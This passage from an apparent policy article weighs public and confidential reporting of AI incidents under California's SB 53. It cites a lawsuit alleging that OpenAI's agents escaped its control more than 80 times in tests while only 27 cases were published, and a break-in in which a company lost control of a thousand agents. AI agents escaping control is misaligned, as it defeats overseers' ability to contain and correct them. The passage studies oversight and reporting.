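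The lawsuit also supports the case for independent detection. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests. The company had made only 27 of those cases public. California's attorney general had subpoenaed it on 30 September. If the figures are right, an investigation of less than two months found about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had published. Some of the unpublished cases may have been trivial or still under review, so the gap does not prove concealment.

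Confidential reports can help limit overreaction. Reports under SB 53 go to the state instead of the public, and the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027. But secrecy would have prevented much of the outside work that followed the break-in, such as volunteers' searches for other websites the agents had used. Anonymity is also harder to keep in AI than in aviation. NASA can describe a pilot's mistake without revealing which of several hundred thousand pilots made it, but readers could easily guess which of a handful of AI companies had lost control of a thousand agents.

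Public reports can mislead even without names. The American database of health problems after vaccination accepts reports whether or not the vaccine was to blame, and during the COVID-19 pandemic many people wrongly treated its count of deaths as a count of deaths caused by vaccines. Counts of AI incidents could mislead people too. Suppose one company reports 20 incidents in 10 million test runs and another reports 5 in 100,000. The second company's incident rate is 25 times the first's, even though it reported fewer incidents. Neither California's law nor New York's requires companies to include the number of runs in an incident report.
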